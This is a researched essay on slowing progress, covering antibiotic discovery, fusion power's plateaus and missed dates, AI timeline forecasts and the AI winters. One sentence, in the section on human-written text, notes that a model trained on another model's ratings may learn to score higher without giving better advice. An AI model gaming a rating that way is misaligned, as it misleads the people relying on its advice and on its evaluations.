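A laboratory that screens the same number of strains every year will make discoveries half as often in its twentieth year as in its tenth. To keep up a steady pace, it must increase its effort exponentially, though it never runs out of discoveries to make, as it would at the top of an S-curve. Five antibiotics are too few to establish the exact curve, but the problem has lasted. *Effective approaches to discover new microbial metabolites in a large strain library* (2021) reports tests of about 11,000 extracts against two dangerous hospital bacteria. The compound found most often was streptothricin, which Waksman had described in 1942.

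The soil itself may not have run out of antibiotics. Waksman's method detects only bacteria that grow quickly in a laboratory and make plenty of antibiotic there, and about 99% of microbial species don't grow under ordinary laboratory conditions. When Lewis wrote, researchers had seen even *Streptomyces coelicolor*, a standard laboratory species, produce only three antibiotics, although its genome contains instructions for about 20 specialised compounds.

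Scientists at the drug company Merck tested an old collection of strains on bacteria they had weakened in one particular enzyme. They found two new kinds of antibiotic, platensimycin and phomallenic acid, which earlier screens had probably overlooked because their effect on ordinary bacteria was weak. Lewis estimates that such tests might find something new in every 10,000 to 100,000 strains instead of every ten million. But both compounds were not very stable in the body, so finding new compounds more often would not necessarily produce more drugs.

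### The attempt to replace the method

The first complete bacterial genome, published in 1995, seemed to offer a way to find antibiotics without searching soil microbes. Companies could look for genes that bacteria need and people lack, make the protein each gene encodes, and use robots to test huge collections of synthetic compounds for ones that block it.

GlaxoSmithKline (GSK) evaluated more than 300 genes and ran 70 screening campaigns in seven years, according to its scientists' paper *Drugs for bad bugs* (2007). The National Research Council's *Challenges in Screening* (2014) reports that the campaigns produced 16 hits (compounds with the desired activity) and five leads (hits worth developing further). Chemists optimised two of the leads, but neither reached human trials.

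AstraZeneca ran another 65 campaigns between 2001 and 2010. Süssmuth, Kulike‐Koczula and colleagues (2025), in *Fighting Antimicrobial Resistance*, describe the success rates of the two programmes as "rather moderate". Both found compounds that bound tightly to a bacterial protein, but few could reach the protein inside a living cell. Tommasi, Brown and colleagues (2015), in *ESKAPEing the labyrinth of antibacterial discovery*, also name getting compounds into the cell as a major obstacle in AstraZeneca's work.

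Gram-negative bacteria, such as *E. coli*, are especially hard for drugs to enter. Their outer membrane blocks most drug-like molecules, pumps expel many of those that get through, and the inner membrane holds back molecules that dissolve well in water. The companies had also filled their collections with compounds suited to human cells. They often chose compounds using Lipinski's rules, which are guidelines for identifying molecules that make good pills, but many antibiotics break these rules.

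Older, cruder screens had done better than high-throughput screening. In the 1930s Gerhard Domagk found the first sulfa drug by testing probably no more than several hundred dyes on infected mice. The drug becomes active only when gut bacteria split it, so a test on bacteria in a dish would have missed it. By 2013 the industry had screened about ten million compounds for antibiotics, and the only drug to come from high-throughput screening was bedaquiline. Janssen found it by testing compounds on live bacteria, without choosing a target protein in advance.

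Lewis proposed working out which properties let a compound enter bacteria, then building collections of compounds that have them. Chemists published rules for this in 2017, and the Global Antibiotic Research and Development Partnership (GARDP), a non-profit organisation, then screened 48,015 compounds, most of them chosen by the new rules, against live drug-resistant bacteria. Rex and Bradford (2024), in *48,015 → 0*, report two confirmed hits and no leads. One screen is not conclusive, and GARDP has since tested many more compounds, but better selection and a more realistic test were not enough to restore the old rate of discovery.

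### Science and money

The usual commercial explanation is that antibiotics earn too little. Patients take them for days, but may take a drug for a chronic disease for decades. Lewis compares atorvastatin, a cholesterol drug with peak sales of $12 billion a year, with levofloxacin, the best-selling antibiotic, at $2.5 billion. Doctors also hold new antibiotics in reserve to delay resistance, which keeps sales low.

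A lack of financial incentive can't explain why the discovery of new antibiotic classes collapsed when it did. Companies were still bringing many antibiotics to market in the 1980s, two decades after the collapse. GSK and AstraZeneca later paid for 135 screening campaigns between them and found very little. Lewis argues that a $2.5 billion market would attract companies if they had a realistic chance of finding a drug to sell.

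Poor financial returns explain much of what happened from about 2000, when large companies began to leave the field and smaller ones with less money took over. They also explain why scientific success may not be enough to keep a developer in business. Achaogen, an American company, won approval for a new antibiotic, plazomicin, in June 2018 and filed for bankruptcy in April 2019. Plazomicin belongs to the same class as streptomycin, so Achaogen had not needed to discover a new one.

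The two causes make each other worse. Rex and Bradford cite an estimate from CARB-X, a partnership that funds early antibiotic research, that it takes about 6,000 basic research projects to produce six important treatments. The revenue from each success therefore has to cover the cost of about a thousand failures. Governments can increase that revenue, as Britain has tried to do by paying a fixed yearly fee for certain antibiotics regardless of how much its hospitals use them. Such a fee would have helped Achaogen, but it doesn't solve scientific problems such as getting a compound through a bacterial membrane.

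### Signs of a restart

The best evidence of a restart is that American regulators approved the first drugs from two new classes in 2025, GSK's gepotidacin for urinary tract infections and zoliflodacin for gonorrhoea. Both drugs block enzymes that an older class, the quinolones, also attacks, but they bind to those enzymes differently. Neither approval covers the resistant hospital infections for which doctors most need new drugs. Roche's zosurabalpin, a candidate for treating one of those infections, stops *Acinetobacter baumannii* from building its outer membrane. Roche announced in 2025 that it would move the drug into the last stage of trials.

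Machine learning has made promising compounds easier to find. In the best-known study, researchers trained a neural network on 2,335 molecules, of which 120 (5%) stopped *E. coli* from growing, then used it to search about 6,100 others. Of the 99 it selected, 51 (52%) stopped *E. coli* from growing, ten times the rate in the training set. One of them, halicin, cleared infected wounds in mice.

A later search for drugs against *A. baumannii* had a lower yield. Süssmuth and colleagues report that 9 of 240 selected molecules (4%) were active, compared with 6% of the training set. The two percentages may rest on different thresholds, so the lower hit rate doesn't prove that the model was useless. One of the nine, abaucin, also worked in an infected-wound test. A third team searched more than 12 million compounds and found one that treated staphylococcal infections in mice.

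These models have one advantage over the screens of the 1990s, because they are trained on tests of whole bacteria, so their predictions reflect whether a compound can get into the cell. But a drug must also be safe, remain stable in the body and reach the infection. Rex and Bradford wrote in 2024 that halicin lacked other properties a drug needs, and none of the three compounds has become an approved medicine.

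Early research is a poor guide to whether antibiotic discovery has restarted. More than 40% of the projects that had not yet reached human trials in 2022 involved new classes, targets or ways of killing bacteria, but Silver points out that this has generally been true of early research. In June 2026 the review *Old drugs, new weapons* still described a discovery "void" and a growing gap between what patients need and what companies supply. Two new classes in a year is a real change after such a long gap, but it will take several more to show that the old pace has returned.

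### Human-written text as a source of easy gains

Developers of language models also began with a rich source they did not have to create. Bacteria had evolved antibiotics over billions of years, and people had filled the internet with text for their own reasons. In each case, a cheap, general method could use up the source in a few decades or less, far faster than it had accumulated. Hobbs and colleagues report that the amount of data used to train leading models has grown 2.6-fold a year since 2010. At that rate, even a stock of text ten times the size of today's largest training set would last less than two and a half years.

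Training on more text may also bring diminishing returns, as screening more soil did. Another million web pages will mostly repeat what a model has already learned, just as another million strains mostly yielded known compounds. If rare facts and skills are spread through text like rare antibiotics through soil, AI would keep improving, but each gain would require more data than the last. The comparison isn't exact, because developers can train on the same text several times, while researchers can discover a class of antibiotics only once.

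The main objection is that AI developers can make more training material. A model can generate problems and solutions, check them, and learn from the ones that pass. Hobbs and colleagues give this as one reason why training sets can probably keep growing until 2030. They also warn that AI-written text on the web could harm future models trained on it. The two claims are compatible because the harm comes from material that nobody has checked.

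Drug companies could also make new compounds. The world's collection of test compounds held fewer than 10,000 in the 1950s and has since grown about a thousandfold, largely through chemical synthesis. That growth did little for antibiotics, partly because the new compounds were the wrong kind and partly because the main test, which measured binding to an isolated protein, was cheap but a poor predictor of whether a compound would cure an infection.

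AI developers have much better tests in mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answers directly. For medical advice or business strategy, they often rely on another model's ratings, and a model trained on those ratings may learn to score higher without giving better advice. Generated data could then pile up without much benefit, as synthetic compounds did. But developers can tell within weeks or months whether new data has improved a model, so they can replace a bad test much sooner than the drug companies did.

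## Fusion power and its missed dates

Fusion releases energy by joining light atomic nuclei, while today's nuclear plants split heavy ones. Drug companies were selling antibiotics long before discovery slowed, but fusion researchers have worked since the early 1950s without a product, and the public knows them best for forecasts that did not come true. Fusion performance stalled for about a quarter of a century, and the field missed a series of dates for the first power plant. The dates began to slip while performance was still improving very fast, so these were separate failures, although people often treat them as one.

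### What the fuel has to achieve

The easiest fusion reaction joins deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen. It produces a helium nucleus, which carries a fifth of the energy, and a neutron, which carries the rest. Nuclei repel each other, so the fuel has to be hot enough to become a plasma, a gas of separate nuclei and electrons. Physicists measure its temperature in kiloelectronvolts (keV), and 1 keV is about 12 million degrees Celsius.

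In 1955 the British engineer John Lawson worked out how good a plasma must be to produce useful energy. Wurzel and Hsu (2021), in *Progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain*, extend Lawson's reasoning to a steady plasma, in which the heat going in equals the heat going out:

outside heating + heating by helium nuclei = radiation + 3nTV/τ.

Here n is the number of nuclei per cubic metre, T the temperature and V the volume, so 3nTV is the heat the plasma holds. The energy confinement time, τ, is how long that much heat takes to leak away. The neutrons escape without heating the plasma.

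Fusion and radiation both depend on collisions, so they grow with the square of the density, n², while heat leakage grows with n/τ, where τ is the confinement time. Dividing the heat balance by n² leaves density and confinement time only as the product nτ, so a higher density can compensate for a shorter confinement time. Below 4.3 keV, however, a plasma radiates more heat than the helium from fusion supplies, whatever its density or confinement time.

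Multiplying nτ by temperature gives the triple product, the usual measure of progress. To release Q times as much energy as the fuel absorbs from outside, a plasma needs

nTτ = 3T² / [(0.2 + 1/Q) × R × E/4 − C√T],

where R measures how readily the nuclei fuse at temperature T, E is the energy of one reaction, and C√T accounts for radiation. The requirement is lowest at 14 keV, about 160 million degrees. There it is 4.6 × 10²⁰ (in keV seconds per cubic metre) for Q = 1, and 2.9 × 10²¹ for ignition, when the helium alone keeps the plasma hot. Real plasmas need more, because they are cooler at the edges and contain impurities.

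### From scientific gain to electricity

News reports of "net energy" usually refer to scientific gain, the fusion energy released divided by the heating energy that enters the machine. This leaves out the electricity lost in making the heating beams or laser light, and the heat lost in generating electricity afterwards. Wurzel and Hsu include both in an engineering gain, the electricity sold divided by the electricity the plant uses itself:

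engineering gain = a × b × (scientific gain + 1) − 1,

where a is the share of the plant's heat that becomes electricity and b is the share of the electricity it uses that becomes heating.

With typical values of 0.4 for a and 0.7 for b, a magnetic machine needs a scientific gain of about 2.6 just to power itself. Lasers are less efficient, with b at 0.1, so a laser plant needs a gain of 24. For a plant worth building, the paper suggests a gain of at least 20 for magnetic machines and 100 for lasers.

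### Fast progress, then a gap

Most of the early records came from tokamaks, doughnut-shaped chambers in which magnetic fields hold the plasma away from the walls. The figures in the table come from *Continuing progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain* (Wurzel and Hsu, 2025).

| Year | Tokamak | Triple product (keV s/m³) |
|---|---|---|
| 1969 | T-3, Soviet Union | 2.0 × 10¹⁶ |
| 1972 | ST, United States | 2.4 × 10¹⁷ |
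| 1976 | PLT, United States | 3.2 × 10¹⁸ |
| 1978 | Alcator A, United States | 2.4 × 10¹⁹ |
| 1984 | Alcator C, United States | 1.2 × 10²⁰ |
| 1991 | JET, Britain | 6.1 × 10²⁰ |
| 1995 | TFTR, United States | 7.9 × 10²⁰ |

The triple product rose 40,000-fold in the 26 years to 1995, doubling about every 20 months, faster than Moore's law. But the doubling time lengthened from about 14 months before 1984 to four years between 1984 and 1995. No tokamak has beaten the 1995 figure.

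The record for scientific gain followed a similar course until laser experiments overtook tokamaks. The National Ignition Facility (NIF) in California fires 192 laser beams into a small metal can, and the resulting X-rays crush a pellet of fuel.

| Date | Machine | Scientific gain |
|---|---|---|
| May 1994 | TFTR | 0.28 |
| October 1997 | JET | 0.63 |
| August 2021 | NIF | 0.69 |
| December 2022 | NIF | 1.5 |
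| February 2024 | NIF | 2.4 |
| April 2025 | NIF | 4.1 |

JET's 1997 record stood for almost 24 years. NIF's best shot, in April 2025, released 8.6 megajoules (MJ) from 2.1 MJ of laser light. Results still vary a good deal. EEPower's *With steady progress fusion tech inches closer to feasibility* reports a shot on 1 October 2025 that released 3.5 MJ, about 1.7 times the laser energy.

NIF's lasers draw roughly 300 MJ of electricity for each shot, so even the record shot returned only about 3% of that energy as heat. Modern lasers would waste much less, but a power plant would also have to fire several times a second, and NIF fires about once a day.

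NIF's jump came from crossing a threshold. Between March and August 2021, the gain rose about tenfold with the same laser energy, while the triple product rose by only about a seventh. Once the centre of the pellet got hot enough, the helium it produced heated it further, and the burn spread into the colder fuel around it. Someone who followed only the triple product would have missed the field's most important result in decades. The triple product can also make a machine look better than it is. TFTR's record triple product came from a plasma at 43 keV, far above the ideal temperature, and that shot had a gain of only 0.16.

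During the tokamak plateau, researchers worked on holding plasmas for longer. JET released about 22 MJ in a single pulse in 1997, 59 MJ in 2021 and 69 MJ in 2023. Its gain was lower in the later runs than in 1997 because the teams were testing methods for a larger machine rather than trying for a record. In early 2025 the French tokamak WEST held a much weaker plasma for 22 minutes.

### Forecasts and the plan of 1976

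Dated forecasts go back almost to the start of the research. The Indian physicist Homi Bhabha told a United Nations conference in 1955 that scientists would learn to control fusion within two decades. Science News' *50 years on, nuclear fusion still hasn't delivered clean energy* reprints a prediction from February 1968 by the physicist David Rose. The table adds later ones from a collection by Takeda, Keeley and Managi (2023), in *How Many Years Away is Fusion Energy?*

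| Made in | Forecaster | Expected | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1955 | Bhabha | Control of fusion | By 1975 |
| 1968 | Rose | Power on the grid | About 1993–2003 |
| 1976 | US government planners | Demonstration plant, if funded | 1990–2005 |
| 1989 | US committee led by John Holdren | Large-scale commercial use | 2015 at the earliest, probably 2030 or later |
| 2005 | McCracken and Stott, in a book on fusion | Power on the grid | By 2035 |
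| 2012 | The same book, second edition | Power on the grid | By 2042 |
| 2012 | European fusion laboratories | Fusion electricity | By 2050 |

The two editions of the book both promise electricity "within 30 years", so the date slipped by seven years in seven years.

The 1976 plan is the most interesting of these because it made the date depend on money. The Energy Research and Development Administration (ERDA), which ran American energy research after the Atomic Energy Commission was broken up, laid out five levels of spending. At the highest, a demonstration plant would run by 1990, and at the next three, by 1993, 1998 and 2005. At the lowest, which roughly continued existing budgets, the planners thought a practical plant might never be built.

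Congress never funded any of the faster programmes. A 1980 law called for a demonstration plant by the end of the century, but oil prices fell and Congress did not provide the money. In 1986 the government finished a $372 million fusion machine in California and mothballed it without running an experiment. After a further cut of about a third in 1996, American spending on magnetic fusion, adjusted for inflation, was well below even the plan's lowest level. In most years since 1990 it has been about half that level or less.

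Fusion's supporters conclude that the technology's arrival always depended on total spending rather than time. They have a point. A forecast of fusion power by 1998 at a given level of funding has not failed if nobody spends the money, and critics who quote only the date misrepresent the planners.

But judging by the machines that did get money, the planners were also too hopeful about the physics. TFTR's builders hoped to reach a gain of about 1 and got 0.28. Around 1980, researchers found that plasmas lost heat faster the more strongly they were heated, a problem the 1976 planners had not allowed for. NIF was also funded, but its managers aimed to achieve ignition by 2012 and took ten years longer. More money would almost certainly have brought fusion sooner, but probably not by 1990 or 1998.

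### Is fusion always thirty years away?

*Nuclear fusion is just 30 years away—and always will be*, a history of the saying, finds it in a printed remark from 1990 by the physicist Robert Park. Turchi (2022), in *Fusion power's future*, a letter drawing on sixty years around plasma research, gives a gloomier version in which the promised wait always matched the age of the research programmes, so it grew from 10 years to 20 and then to 30.

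The two versions differ in how fast the date recedes, which can be measured as slip:

slip = change in the predicted date ÷ years between the two forecasts.

A slip of 0 means the forecast is on schedule. A slip of 1 means the goal stays the same number of years away, as in the usual joke about fusion. Turchi's version has a slip of 2, because the expected date of the reactor moved back twenty years for every ten years of work.

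Takeda and colleagues tested the saying against 45 published statements from 1986 to 2022. They fitted a curve to the expected waits until a first plant supplies the grid. The dates in the last column follow from those waits.

| Around | Expected wait (years) | Implied date |
|---|---|---|
| 1993 | 19.3 | 2012 |
| 2003 | 28.3 | 2031 |
| 2013 | 27.8 | 2041 |
| 2023 | 17.8 | 2041 |

On these figures, the slip was about 1.4 between 1993 and 2013, worse than the joke implies, and then fell to zero. The paper concludes that the joke is wrong and that progress is accelerating.

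The data are too weak for such a confident answer. The searches used phrases such as "years away", which often appear in jokes, and the dataset counts those jokes as forecasts. About a dozen of the 45 entries are versions of the saying that fusion is always some number of years away. One of these is a book written partly "to dispel the notion that fusion is always 50 years away", which is recorded as a forecast of 50 years. Part of the apparent progress towards commercial fusion comes from changes in the number used in the joke, which was mostly 50 years between 1996 and 2011, 40 in 2014 and 2015, and 30 from 2018.

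Both straight lines fitted to the same data slope downwards, but neither slope is statistically significant. Several of the most optimistic recent statements also repeat the hopes of companies that were raising money. The wait has varied too much across the collection to call it fixed, but the collection can't show that the dates have stopped slipping, because the forecasts used for the last row have not come due.

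### Why each step took longer

Heat escapes from a tokamak mainly by drifting outwards through the plasma. It has further to travel in a wider plasma, so the simplest way to lengthen the confinement time is to build a bigger machine. T-3 held its heat for 3 thousandths of a second, and JET for about half a second. ITER, an international tokamak under construction in southern France, should reach 3.7 seconds with a plasma about ten times the volume of JET's. Its designers expect it to release 500 megawatts from 50 megawatts of heating, a gain of 10, but it will not generate electricity.

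Early tokamaks fitted in a laboratory, and a national programme could build a new one every few years. ITER costs more than any one country wants to pay alone. The United States and the Soviet Union proposed the project in 1985, and in 2006 the seven members signed the agreement to build it. At the time, they expected construction to cost about €5 billion and the first plasma to form in 2016.

| Schedule adopted in | Start of deuterium-tritium operation |
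|---|---|
| 2010 | 2027 |
| 2016 | 2035 |
| 2024 | 2039 |

That is a slip of 12 years in 14, or about 0.86 years per year. The 2024 plan also added around €5 billion to a cost that already exceeded €20 billion. Some of the delay comes from dividing the work among the members, each of which supplies parts from its own industry. In 2022 the project had to repair cracked cooling pipes and large sections of the vessel that did not fit together properly.

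The triple product therefore plateaued partly because TFTR closed in 1997 and JET in 2023, and nobody built a successor large enough to beat them. Researchers still had physical grounds to expect better results from a bigger tokamak, so they had not reached a limit like the one that stopped processor clock speeds. But a tokamak of the size they needed took decades to produce a result.

### Private machines in late 2026

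Companies are trying to avoid the ITER problem with smaller machines. Commonwealth Fusion Systems, a spin-off from MIT, is building a tokamak called SPARC with a plasma about a fortieth of ITER's volume. It relies on newer superconductors that allow a field of about 12 tesla, compared with about 5 in ITER. The pressure a magnetic field can hold rises with the square of its strength, and fusion power rises with the square of the pressure, so power per cubic metre grows with the fourth power of the field:

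(12 / 5.3)⁴ ≈ 26.

SPARC was due to start in 2025, and Wurzel and Hsu list it for 2027. In August 2026 the chief executive of Commonwealth Fusion Systems, the company building it, said SPARC was "about 80% complete" (Trabish 2026, *Commonwealth Fusion Systems aims to complete demonstration reactor with $1B funding round*). Trabish found experts divided over how soon commercial fusion could follow. Shankland (2026), writing for the company in *Why CFS is confident we'll demonstrate net fusion energy*, predicts that SPARC will be the second machine, after NIF, to reach a gain above 1. If SPARC works, it will end the tokamak plateau by a new method, at far less than ITER's cost.

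Helion, which compresses rings of plasma with pulsed magnets, has set the boldest date. TechSpot's *Fusion startups keep promising power plants, the physics still says otherwise* (2026) reports that Helion still plans to supply electricity to Microsoft by 2028. But Neuhauser (2026) writes in *Helion's shifts goalpost on fusion energy* that the company, valued at $15.5 billion, has begun to hedge on its timeline. Helion had aimed to demonstrate net electricity in 2024.

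Other companies are further from a power plant. Pacific Fusion, which plans to crush fuel with huge pulses of current, broke ground on a research and manufacturing campus in New Mexico in August, according to the American nuclear weapons agency (NNSA, 2026). MindLounge's *Why there's a fusion 'breakthrough' every year, but still no power plant* (2026) reports that General Fusion announced in October that its plasma had passed 1 keV. That is about a fourteenth of the ideal temperature. *Fuse Touts 'Highest' Neutron Yield by Any Fusion Company* (Proctor, 2026) reports a company record of 1.27 × 10¹² neutrons from one shot. NIF's best shot must have produced about 3 × 10¹⁸, more than two million times as many.

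Fusion funding is less scarce than it was in the 1990s. The industry has raised $14.2 billion since 2021 (Marshall, *Fusion investments surge 69 percent as first company goes public*, 2026). Commonwealth Fusion Systems alone raised $863 million in 2025 and $1 billion in 2026 (World Nuclear News, *Commonwealth Fusion Systems raises a further USD1 billion*, 2026). The next few years should therefore help settle the old argument over whether a lack of money or unsolved physics problems held fusion back.

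### Receding dates in AI

In October 2026, the Australian economist John Quiggin published *The Singularity has been postponed* (Quiggin, 2026), a blog post subtitled "Like fusion power, superhuman AI is 20 years away." The post mostly reprints a 2005 review of a book by Ray Kurzweil and does not develop the comparison. The reprint lends the comparison force because many of the claims that Quiggin doubted in 2005 are still being made. Quiggin was less definite in November, in *The singularity and the knife-edge* (Quiggin, 2026). AI might take over the economy, or it might transform a few fields, such as coding and mathematics, and leave most others alone. Quiggin found the second outcome a bit more plausible but added that "no one can tell for sure."

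In *What Happens When 'Superintelligence' Doesn't Appear in a Few Months?*, Donovan (2025), a longtime supporter of fusion, recognises in AI the same promise of a technological revolution that is always one more round of investment away.

There is good evidence that AI forecasts used to follow the pattern in the fusion joke. *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) collected 95 dated predictions of human-level AI going back to 1950. More than a third put it 15 to 25 years after the prediction. Experts' forecasts looked much like everyone else's, and forecasts that had already failed looked much like those still open. If people give the same wait in 1970 and 2010, the predicted date moves back about one year for each year that passes, and a reader learns almost nothing from the number. However, the collection mixes different people and definitions, so it can't show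 how any one forecaster changed their mind.

Katja Grace and colleagues asked researchers who had published at leading AI conferences when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. The typical answer for a 50% chance was about 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2060 in 2022 and 2047 in 2023. The answers depended heavily on the wording. When the 2023 survey asked about automating every occupation instead, the typical answer was 2116, though that was also 48 years earlier than in the 2022 survey.

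Some prominent forecasters have since moved their dates even earlier. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, reports that all its authors think AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slow it down. Previously, the earliest forecast among them gave only a 50% chance of that before 2029. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects AI to match the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier that year, he had put superintelligence most of a decade away. These forecasts moved earlier, while fusion's dates kept moving later. Quiggin's "20 years" describes the AI forecasts of 2005 better than those of 2026.

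Dates that move closer can still be wrong. The AI Futures Project had moved its own dates later during 2025, so its forecasts have moved in both directions. Fusion forecasters also became more hopeful when investors arrived, without a working plant to justify it. The recent AI revisions are more persuasive because they followed results. Patel's main reason was the speed of AI's progress in mathematics, and the AI Futures Project relied on an estimate of how much AI already speeds up one laboratory's research. The revised forecasts are also easy to check, because a forecast for 2027 can soon be compared with what happened.

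The biggest difference between fusion and AI is that developers can sell an unfinished version of AI. A tokamak with a gain of 0.6, or even 2, produces nothing that anyone will buy, so for seventy years the field has depended on governments and investors who were willing to wait. AI developers sell each model, including those far below the level that forecasters argue about, and can spend the income on the next one. If superhuman AI missed its forecast date, investors would be disappointed, but the companies would still have customers.

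AI developers can also learn from a new model within months, whereas ITER's designers will wait more than thirty years for results from their main experiment. AI would resemble fusion more closely if each improvement required a machine so expensive that only a group of governments could build it. Developers use more computing power for each generation of models, so the cost and construction time of the largest data centres are worth watching.

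Fusion researchers have known since 1955 what temperature, density and confinement time they need (the Lawson criterion), and they still got the dates wrong by decades. AI forecasters are worse off in one respect, because nobody has an equivalent criterion for superhuman AI. They can extrapolate a trend in AI's abilities, but they can't calculate how far it must continue to reach the goal. The goal might be further away than it looks, as it was for the builders of TFTR. Or researchers might cross a threshold suddenly, as they did at NIF in 2021, after years of results that showed little sign of it.

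## The AI winters

AI researchers made bold forecasts in the same years as fusion researchers. In 1960 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, expected machines to be technically capable of replacing people in every job in an organisation in "much less than 25 years". According to the usual account, funders lost patience with AI in the 1970s and again in the late 1980s. These periods, when AI's funding and reputation fell sharply, are called AI winters. Clock speed and airliner speed measure what a technology can do, whereas a winter is a fall in what people will pay for it, so the technology can keep improving during one.

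The AI winters are usually dated to 1974–1980 and 1987–1993. The historian Thomas Haigh disputes these dates in a series of columns for *Communications of the ACM*, a computer science magazine. *There Was No 'First AI Winter'* (2023) argues that AI grew steadily through the 1970s, and *How the AI Boom Went Bust* (2024) argues that the later winter lasted two decades. If Haigh is right, a forecaster who bases the length of a stall on AI's own history should use about twenty years rather than six.

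### The cuts of the 1960s and 1970s

The first big funding cut was to machine translation. Three American agencies, including the Department of Defense, had funded it for about a decade, mainly to read Russian documents. In 1964 they set up a committee, known as ALPAC, which reported in November 1966. Hutchins (1996) summarizes its findings in *ALPAC*. There was no shortage of human translators, since one government service had 4,000 under contract and used about 300 a month. An Air Force unit needed 109 days to produce a corrected machine translation, while outside translators took at least 65. Uncorrected output took about twice as long to read, which made human translation cheaper for any document with more than 20 readers.

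American government funding for machine translation, which had been small, then largely disappeared for about twenty years. The committee's chapter, *Automatic Language Processing and Computational Linguistics*, puts the earlier spending at about $20 million over ten years. Hutchins thinks the true figure was nearer $12–13 million, because much of the money probably went on computer equipment. Some research continued, including at the University of Texas, which worked on machine translation until 1975 and started again in 1978 with money from the German company Siemens. The committee wanted more work on how computers could process language in general. Nelson (1967) reported that its chairman, John Pierce, suggested $2.5 to $3 million a year for this, which was more than machine translation had been getting.

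Britain's cut is usually blamed on James Lighthill, an applied mathematician. The Science Research Council, which funded university research, asked him for an outsider's view of AI. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Lighthill (1972) promised only to describe how the field looked to a lay person after two months of reading. According to the Royal Society (2025), he thought that factory automation had brought real gains and that computers had helped psychology and neurology, but he dismissed attempts to build a general science of machine intelligence between the two.

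The report, published in 1973, was less independent than it looked. *What is science for?* (Agar, 2020) shows that the council steered Lighthill before he began work. Haigh says the council wanted to justify withdrawing money from Donald Michie's laboratory in Edinburgh, the most important AI centre in Britain. If Haigh is right, the council had already lost faith, and the report mostly gave it a reason to act.

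American defence money mattered far more. Haigh cites reports that in the 1960s the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, renamed DARPA in 1972) outspent all the world's other AI funders combined. MIT and Stanford received the largest share, without competitive review or promised results. In 1969, during the Vietnam War, Congress passed the Mansfield Amendment, which limited the Defense Department to research with a direct military use. *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002) explains that Congress repealed the amendment a year later, but the department kept the stricter policy. George Heilmeier, who ran DARPA from 1975 to 1977, went through every research contract looking for concrete products and deadlines. AI researchers weakened their case by telling him they were too busy to write proposals.

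Speech recognition was one of the fields that lost funding. The National Academies' *Developments in Artificial Intelligence* (1999) describes a DARPA programme that spent $3 million a year from 1971 on systems meant to understand about 1,000 spoken words. After five years, a system called Harpy came close to the targets and may have beaten them, but nobody had settled the details of the test in advance. Some DARPA managers concluded that the programme had failed, and the agency dropped its plan to fund a second five years.

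DARPA changed what it funded much more than how much it spent. Its AI funding for MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon "did not cease or even diminish much", according to the National Academies. Heilmeier held the budget of DARPA's computing office flat, so inflation cut it in real terms. Basic research fell from about 60% of that budget in the early 1970s to 42% in 1980. The budget recovered to $82 million by 1982. These figures cover all of the office's computing research, so AI funding may have fared worse than the total.

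### Was there a winter in the 1970s?

Haigh's best evidence is the membership of SIGART, the AI group within the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main American society for computer scientists. SIGART had 1,241 members in 1973, about twice as many as in 1969, and 3,500 by mid-1978, when the winter should have been at its worst. The ACM as a whole grew by less than half between 1969 and 1978. Nearly 1,000 people registered for the main international AI conference in 1977, American researchers founded a national AI association in 1979, and the phrase "artificial intelligence" became steadily more common in books.

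The label "AI winter" also seems to have come later. In 1984 Drew McDermott, a Yale professor, told a conference panel that some people were using it, by analogy with nuclear winter, for a collapse that might be coming. TWiT, a podcast network that interviewed Haigh, traces the idea of a 1970s freeze to insiders at a few privileged laboratories who had lost easy government money, and who also wrote the memoirs and gave the keynote speeches.

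The usual account still has much in its favour. AI's founders had made promises they could not keep, and Technology's Stories links the ARPA cuts of the early 1970s directly to the failure to build thinking machines. If one agency supplied most of the world's AI funding, losing its support was serious regardless of how many people joined an AI society.

Membership also measures interest, not paid research. AI may simply have grown along with computer science as a whole. American universities awarded 2,388 bachelor's degrees in computer science in 1970–71 and 15,121 in 1980–81. At a steady rate, that is growth of about 2.5 times every five years, not far below SIGART's 2.8 times between 1973 and 1978.

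Even so, Haigh is right that the field was not in general decline, since its membership nearly tripled in five years. The winters of the 1970s were local, affecting machine translation in the United States, Michie's kind of AI in Britain, and neural networks almost everywhere. The famous American laboratories kept most of their funding but had to explain what it was for.

### Expert systems and the boom of the 1980s

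Expert systems, the method behind the next boom, came out of the supposed winter. An expert system stores a specialist's knowledge as a few hundred if-then rules, and a separate program, the inference engine, works out which rules apply to each case. Stanford researchers began the first one, Dendral, in 1965 to work out the structure of molecules. They built Mycin, which diagnosed blood infections, between 1972 and 1980. By then many researchers had decided that general reasoning was of little use without a lot of specific knowledge, and that the practical way to supply that knowledge was to stick to one narrow subject.

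Companies liked the idea of replacing scarce experts. The usual example was XCON, which turned customers' orders for Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) computers into lists of compatible parts. It began with 480 rules. DEC said that XCON and a related system saved more than $40 million a year. *Implications for AI Research* (Senator, 2026) cites estimates that commercial investment in expert systems reached about $1 billion in 1985.

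Governments joined in because they feared competition from Japan. In October 1981 the Japanese trade ministry announced a ten-year "Fifth Generation" project to build computers with human intelligence. Britain and Europe started their own programmes, and in 1983 DARPA launched the Strategic Computing Initiative, on which it planned to spend $1 billion over ten years. DARPA promised the Army a self-driving vehicle, the Air Force an automated assistant for pilots, and the Navy a battle-management system. American federal spending on AI research rose from $106 million in 1984 to $274 million in 1988.

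At a 1984 panel, Drew McDermott sketched a worst case in which, within five years, the autonomous vehicle would fail, Japan's Fifth Generation project would go nowhere, every start-up would close, and nobody could get money for anything connected with AI.

### The collapse

The market for Lisp machines, expensive workstations designed to run the programming language most AI researchers used, collapsed early in the second AI winter. The reason had little to do with AI. Sun and other makers of general-purpose workstations had far more customers, and their machines could soon run the same kind of software for much less. Ordinary processors were improving too quickly for a specialised machine to keep its lead.

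Expert systems had deeper problems. They gave unreliable answers at the edge of their subject, they could not learn, and people had to keep editing their rules as the world changed. They were supposed to save on experts, but by 1989 DEC employed 59 technical staff to maintain its systems, an expense few other companies could afford. Senator adds that many systems automated only a small part of a job. Doctors, for example, spend little of their time on diagnosis. Teknowledge, Inference, Carnegie Group and IntelliCorp, the best-known companies selling expert-system tools, no longer exist.

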